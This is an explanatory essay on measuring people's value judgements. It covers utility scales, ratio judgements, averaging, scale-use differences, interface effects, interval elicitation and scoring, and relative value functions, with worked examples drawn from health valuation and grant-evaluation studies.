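Utility functions with different zeros, units and spreads can fit the same person's answers equally well. Suppose a program gives option A a value of 58, B a value of 17 and C a value of 1. Multiplying all three values by 10 changes the unit, and adding 5 to each moves the zero. Squaring them changes the spread, making A worth 3,364 times as much as C instead of 58 times. All three changes keep the options in the same order, so a program that only has to recommend the best one to this person will still choose A. But researchers have to account for these differences if they want to average several people's numbers or compare them with numbers from another survey.

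### Choosing a zero and a unit

The health scale assigns 0 to being dead and 1 to full health, so researchers can average people's values and add up a treatment's benefits across patients. This convention assumes that the difference between being dead and being in full health counts equally for everyone, which time trade-off answers cannot confirm.

A negative value has a clear meaning on this scale, but the task limits how low it can go. *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L* (Jiang, Shaw and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for states worse than being dead, in which both lives include ten extra years of full health. Suppose someone finds 4 years of full health as good as 10 years of full health followed by 10 years in the state. The state's value is then (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. Someone who would give up all the healthy years gets −1, however much worse than death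 they think the state is.

If every item has a positive value, ratio judgements need only a unit to set the scale. In the 2022 trial with 15 documents, Sempere gave *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* a value of 1 because it seemed very good but not unattainably good, and was near the middle of the range. Moss notes that any other document would have worked. For one person, changing the reference item only multiplies every value by the same number.

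When several people's values are averaged, the choice of which item to set at 1 can change the result. Suppose Ana says that Q is worth 10 times as much as P, and Ben says that P is worth 10 times as much as Q. If P is set at 1, Ana's value for Q is 10 and Ben's is 0.1. The average is 5.05, so Q looks about five times as valuable as P. If Q is set at 1 instead, P looks about five times as valuable as Q. The geometric mean avoids this problem, since √(10 × 0.1) = 1 in both cases. Sempere used geometric means to combine the participants' values.

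A badly judged reference item still distorts the results. If one of six participants overrates it by a factor of 10, all of that person's other values are 10 times too low, and the group's geometric means for the other 14 documents fall by a factor of about 1.5. People also appear to agree perfectly about the reference item, because everyone's value for it is 1. Sempere suggests using several reference points. A simple way to do this is to scale each person's values so that their geometric mean is 1, which leaves most of the error with the overrated document.

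Ratios and geometric means stop working when some items do harm. If two grants have values of 6 and 2, their ratio is 3. The ratio is also 3 if the values are −6 and −2, although the first grant is then the worse one. If the first value is 6 and the second drops slightly from 0.1 to −0.1, the ratio changes from 60 to −60. The geometric mean can also be undefined, because the product of a positive and a negative value has no real square root. In a follow-up to Sempere's trial, researchers valued nine grants that the funder Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 for AI safety, which is work on preventing harm from AI. Some of their estimates were negative, which badly distorted the combined results.

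An alternative is to set "no effect" at 0 and a clearly good item at 1, ask people to place the other items on that scale, and use ordinary averages. These averages depend on the reference item, so it should be one whose value people largely agree on. The instructions should also define 0. In the grants experiment, 0 meant a grant with no effects, regardless of what else the money could have paid for, but the instructions didn't say this explicitly. A participant who counted the lost opportunity would have given a grant with no effects a negative value.

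### Why some people's numbers spread further

In the 2022 trial, Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of 10), so the top document was worth about 126,000 times as much as the bottom one. Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Part of Leech's range seems to come from the calculation. Sempere averaged over different chains of answers linking each document to the reference document, and gave long chains as much weight as direct comparisons. Moss's least-squares fit to Leech's answers gives a range of only about 9 orders of magnitude. That is still wide, and Leech may see larger differences in value than Moorhouse does. But Leech may also use larger numbers for the same differences. If so, Leech would say "300 times" where Moorhouse says "10 times", and the two might not disagree about the documents at all.

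Moss's measure of agreement can't settle this, because it falls both when people rank items differently and when they spread them differently. Moorhouse and Leech's score of 0.40 out of a possible 1, the lowest of any pair, could reflect either or both. Giving everyone the same spread wouldn't settle this either, because it would also remove any real disagreement about how much the documents differ.

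A designer can learn more about how people use a scale by asking them to rate things that are the same for everyone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists three common concerns about people's ratings of their own lives, one of which is whether "6 out of 10" means the same to different people. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) analysed responses from 3,358 people who rated their lives from 0 to 100 and also answered 18 calibration questions. Half of these questions were visual, such as how dark a circle was, and half described a situation for people to rate.

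People's answers differed mainly in how high their numbers were overall and how much of the scale they used. Suppose most people rate three circles at 20, 50 and 80, but one person rates them at 35, 50 and 65. That person uses half as much of the scale, so a life satisfaction rating of 60 from them corresponds to 70 on most people's scale. Benjamin and colleagues warn that correcting individuals' ratings this way is biased and noisy when there are few calibration questions, so they adjust group statistics instead. Accounting for scale use and response errors reduced the variance in reported well-being by more than half.

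They also estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use applies to all topics, while the rest depends on the topic. Questions about circles would therefore miss much of the variation. Written situations can be closer to the topic, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives and so rate different things.

A similar test could work for ratio judgements, with the designer showing two pictures of dots and asking how many times as many dots one has as the other. If Leech said 300 and Moorhouse said 10, much of the difference between their document values would probably come from how they use numbers. If both said about 10, a real disagreement about the documents would be more likely. The designer could also test large ratios by offering choices. Someone who says that A is a million times as valuable as B should prefer losing a thousand documents like B to losing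 A.

People also differ in how they use dollar amounts. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade compare dollar answers to laboratory tasks in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones, with no reference tone to fix the scale. Some people use high numbers throughout, and others use low ones. When people set punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish a company, differences between the cases explained only 6% of the variance in the awards. After a logarithmic transformation of the awards, they explained 42%. The dollar answers contained information about the cases, but large differences in how people used the scale obscured it.

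Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the amounts mean much. People tend to say they would pay more than they really do, and the amounts they state are only weakly related, if at all, to their income or their involvement in the issue. Kahneman and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary number in the question can shift answers towards it. This point is less certain, since Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that studies of the effect on preferences have had inconsistent results.

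### Strong preferences and low noise

People who only choose between options don't have to use numbers, but their choices still don't determine the unit of utility. In the earlier logistic example, picking A over B 80% of the time implied a utility difference of 1.4*σ*, where *σ* is the noise in the person's answers. The difference could be 14 with a noise of 10, or 1.4 with a noise of 1. From the choices, we can estimate only the difference multiplied by the person's precision, 1/*σ*, which is 1.4 in both cases. Repeating the question doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 80% more accurate.

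*Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that most models simply set this precision to 1. Differences in noise between people can then look like differences in how much they care. Suppose an apartment finder estimates these weights:

| | Balcony | Each euro of monthly rent | Balcony in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | −0.010 | €100 |
| Ben | 0.5 | −0.005 | €100 |

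Ana's weights for rent and a balcony are twice as large as Ben's, which could mean that she cares more about both or only that he answers less consistently. Dividing each person's balcony weight by their rent weight cancels the effect of inconsistency and shows that a balcony is worth €100 a month to each of them. Comparing people by these amounts is therefore safer than comparing them by their weights.

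The same problem affects health surveys. *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation* (Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk, 2024) allowed precision to differ between respondents and found that this affected the estimated values of health states.

Response times can add some information. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a limit and they choose. Let *r* be the strength of the preference and *a* the limit, which is higher for more cautious people. If the noise in the evidence is set at 1:

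- the chance of choosing the preferred option is 1/(1 + e^(−2*ar*))
- the average decision time is (*a*/*r*) × tanh(*ar*), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent

We can estimate only the product *ar* from the choices, but decision times also depend on *a*/*r*. Suppose two people both choose their preferred option 88% of the time, so *ar* is 1 for each, but one takes four times as long to decide. That person's *a*/*r* must be four times as large, so they are twice as cautious and their preference is half as strong.

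*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found in an experiment that response times helped predict people's choices between earlier and later payments. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response times often correlate with the utility differences that models infer from choices alone. But people may also answer slowly because a description is long or a phone call interrupts them. Comparisons between people also assume that the noise in the evidence is the same for everyone, because the model sets it at 1.

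### How the interface changes the numbers

Sliders can pull numbers towards the end of the scale. Thomas, Kyung and colleagues (2019), in *Slider Scale or Text Box*, found this effect when people stated payments. People who type an amount judge it relative to the start of the range, while people who use a slider also compare it with the end. Markovits and Liu (2024), in *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?*, asked people how much they would need to be paid to discuss their political opinions. They randomly set the slider's maximum to $50, $100 or $200, which affected both the spread of the answers and how many people chose the maximum.

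Typing a number may take more work than moving a slider, as YouGov's *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses* notes, but sliders may be harder to use with a mouse than on a touch screen.

An ordinary slider is also too coarse for ratio judgements. If it runs from 1 to 10,000 over 500 pixels, each pixel covers about 20 units, so 2 and 10 fall on the same pixel. A logarithmic slider gives each factor of 10 the same 125 pixels. But it still has an end point, and someone who misreads the spacing may think the middle, 100, is half of the maximum. It seems better to let people type a ratio and then show them what it means, for example "One A is worth 1,000 Bs".

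The way a program searches for an answer also affects the result. Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001), in *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview*, studied 149 patients with symptoms of depression. The patients answered a standard gamble both as a single open question and in a computer interview that adjusted the chances until they were indifferent. The average utility was 0.90 with the single question and 0.80 with the interview. Switching from the question to the interview would therefore double the estimated benefit of a treatment that restored full health, from 0.10 to 0.20.

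An answer of 1.0 means that a patient would accept no risk of death for a cure. More than 90% of the patients who gave this answer on the single question gave less than 1.0 in the interview. Many had probably not considered a very small risk until the program offered one. The correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.54, so a designer can't convert one into the other by subtracting 0.10. Some of this disagreement may come from the one to two weeks between the two methods, because people's answers also vary over time.

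Jiang and colleagues found even larger differences between an online survey and face-to-face interviews. Both used the time trade-off and the same health states, with 501 people online and 1,134 in person:

| | Online | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Values below zero | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| Estimated value of the worst state | 0.40 | −0.31 |
| People who didn't give the worst state the lowest value | 41.3% | 12.2% |
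| People who finished every task in three steps or fewer | 15.8% | 3.7% |

After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, along with answers that respondents had flagged as wrong, 24.0% of the face-to-face values were below zero. A treatment that moved a patient from the worst state to full health would gain 0.60 per year according to the online estimate and 1.31 according to the face-to-face estimate.

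The online respondents seem more likely to have misunderstood the task than to have been less willing to call a state worse than death. They reached the part of the task for such states about as often as the others, in 23–24% of tasks, but ended with a negative value much less often. Their values also resembled those of the 72 face-to-face respondents who, according to the interviewers, hadn't understood the task.

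However, Jiang and colleagues did not assign people to the two surveys at random. The online respondents came from survey panels, were less healthy and earned a few dollars instead of $30. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the missing interviewer. Anyone who wants to combine values from two survey methods should measure the difference by having some people use both.

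### Asking for ranges

A range can show how unsure someone is. After the 2022 trial, Sempere changed the tool to accept answers such as "1 to 10". The tool treats this as a 90% interval, so the person should think there is a 5% chance that the ratio is below 1 and a 5% chance that it is above 10. The middle value is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2.

Other interfaces avoid typing. *Capturing richer information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2021) has people draw an ellipse along a scale to mark a range. *Eliciting beliefs when the distribution matters* (Crosetto and De Haan) compared several ways of entering a whole distribution and found that the fewest people gave up when they could draw it by clicking and dragging points.

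Suppose A is 1 to 10 times as valuable as B, and B is 1 to 10 times as valuable as C. A program that multiplies the end points gets a range of 1 to 100 for the ratio of A to C. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because both ratios are unlikely to be near the same extreme. In that case, the correct 90% interval is about 2 to 51.

Moss suggests giving more weight to answers with narrower ranges when fitting a utility function. This works if people know how uncertain they are, but otherwise the most overconfident answers will have the most influence. Moss also doubts that ranges are worth the extra effort, since inconsistencies among a person's single-number answers already give an idea of their uncertainty.

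The grants experiment shows how unreliable stated ranges can be. Most of the six researchers used two methods to value the nine grants. With Sempere's tool, they compared pairs of grants and gave ranges for the ratios of their values. With the other method, they compared each grant with a reference grant from the same group, then compared the reference grants with a year of one leading researcher's work. In many cases, a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant didn't overlap, as if they had said "10 to 100" with one method and "500 to 1,000" with the other.

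When two intervals don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. Each well-calibrated 90% interval misses 10% of the time, so two such intervals should fail to overlap in at most 20% of cases. If they fail to overlap more often, the intervals are too narrow or the two methods measure different things. Both are possible here, because the instructions didn't make it entirely clear whether people should estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value.

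After an hour of discussion, the participants' new intervals mostly overlapped. They may have learned from each other, or some may have deferred to the group. Wide intervals also overlap easily, and one participant gave a grant an interval of 0.1 to 1,000 on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100.

### Scoring the ranges

A good scoring rule rewards intervals for being narrow and penalises them for missing the value. A standard rule for 90% intervals adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which it misses, and lower scores are better. For ratios, both can be measured in powers of ten. Suppose the value turns out to be 200:

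| Interval | Width | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 7.0 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 100 to 300 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.5 |

The factor of 20 gives people a reason to state their uncertainty honestly. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times as much whenever the value lies above the limit. If that happens 5% of the time, the two effects cancel out on average. People therefore get the best average score by leaving a 5% chance that the value lies above the upper limit and a 5% chance that it lies below the lower one.

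The designer should also count how many intervals contain the true value. If a well-calibrated person gives 20 intervals at 90% confidence, about 18 should contain it, and there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer will. People are often far too confident. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reported in 1982 that 90% intervals often contained the true answer half the time or less.

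*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a method that may help. Instead of stating a range, people make a series of choices, and a program works out which values those choices leave possible. In the paper's four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence and produced best guesses that were more accurate than direct estimates. But those experiments involved perception, factual knowledge and forecasts, where researchers can check the answers.

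A preference has no correct answer to check. The designer can instead ask people to predict a later judgement, such as the value they or an expert panel will give a grant after reading a full evaluation. The score then measures how well they predicted that judgement, which may itself be wrong. If the later judgement is the same person's answer to the same question, the score measures only whether they know how stable their answers are.

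### Relative value functions

Separate ranges leave out how the uncertainties are related. Suppose we estimate that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, depending on who receives it, and that $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. A program that treats these estimates as independent will calculate a greater than one-in-three chance that $1 is worth more than $5.

In 2023, the institute behind Sempere's tool proposed relative value functions to solve this problem. Each is a program that takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. To compare $5 with $1, the program runs many simulations. Each one draws a single value for a dollar and uses it for both items, so the uncertainty about that value cancels. The resulting ratio is close to 5, or slightly less if each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before.

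The function can still return a very uncertain ratio between $5 and a small risk of death. Different groups can also estimate different items and connect their estimates through a shared item. People who disagree about whether climate projects are worth more than nuclear risk projects may still agree on the ratios within each type of project.

Someone has to write and maintain the code, though, and a single ratio still breaks down when values may be zero or negative. The proposal therefore keeps the two values as a pair instead of dividing them. Also, if the code gives each item one value in every simulated case, its ratios always multiply consistently, even when the person's judgements conflict. The code will hide any conflict the person doesn't resolve before writing it.

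A more basic objection is that an item's value may change from one comparison to another. Someone may picture a hospital's budget when comparing $10 million with a child's life, but a rich person's bank account when comparing the same sum with a yacht. The $10 million then means something different in each ratio, so multiplying the ratios won't give a meaningful ratio between the yacht and the child's life. One reply is to include the context in the item, for example "£52 for a person who earns £57,000 a year". This helps with circumstances the designer can list, but people may still judge a fully described item differently depending on what it is compared with.

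Evidence suggests this happens mainly across categories. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of seven pairs of problems, each with one environmental and one public health problem. When people considered the problems separately, only 41% of those who gave different amounts offered more for the health problem. When other people had to choose between the two, 66% of the choices favoured the health problem. For pairs from the same category, the two methods gave similar results.

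Kahneman and colleagues think choices may be the better guide in such cases, because comparing options brings more considerations to mind. But *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* found in 22 studies that the surrounding options influenced people's choices more than the prices they said they would pay. People also compare those prices with outside standards, such as market prices. So for comparisons across categories, it seems best to show everyone the same broad set of options and to store that set with their answers.
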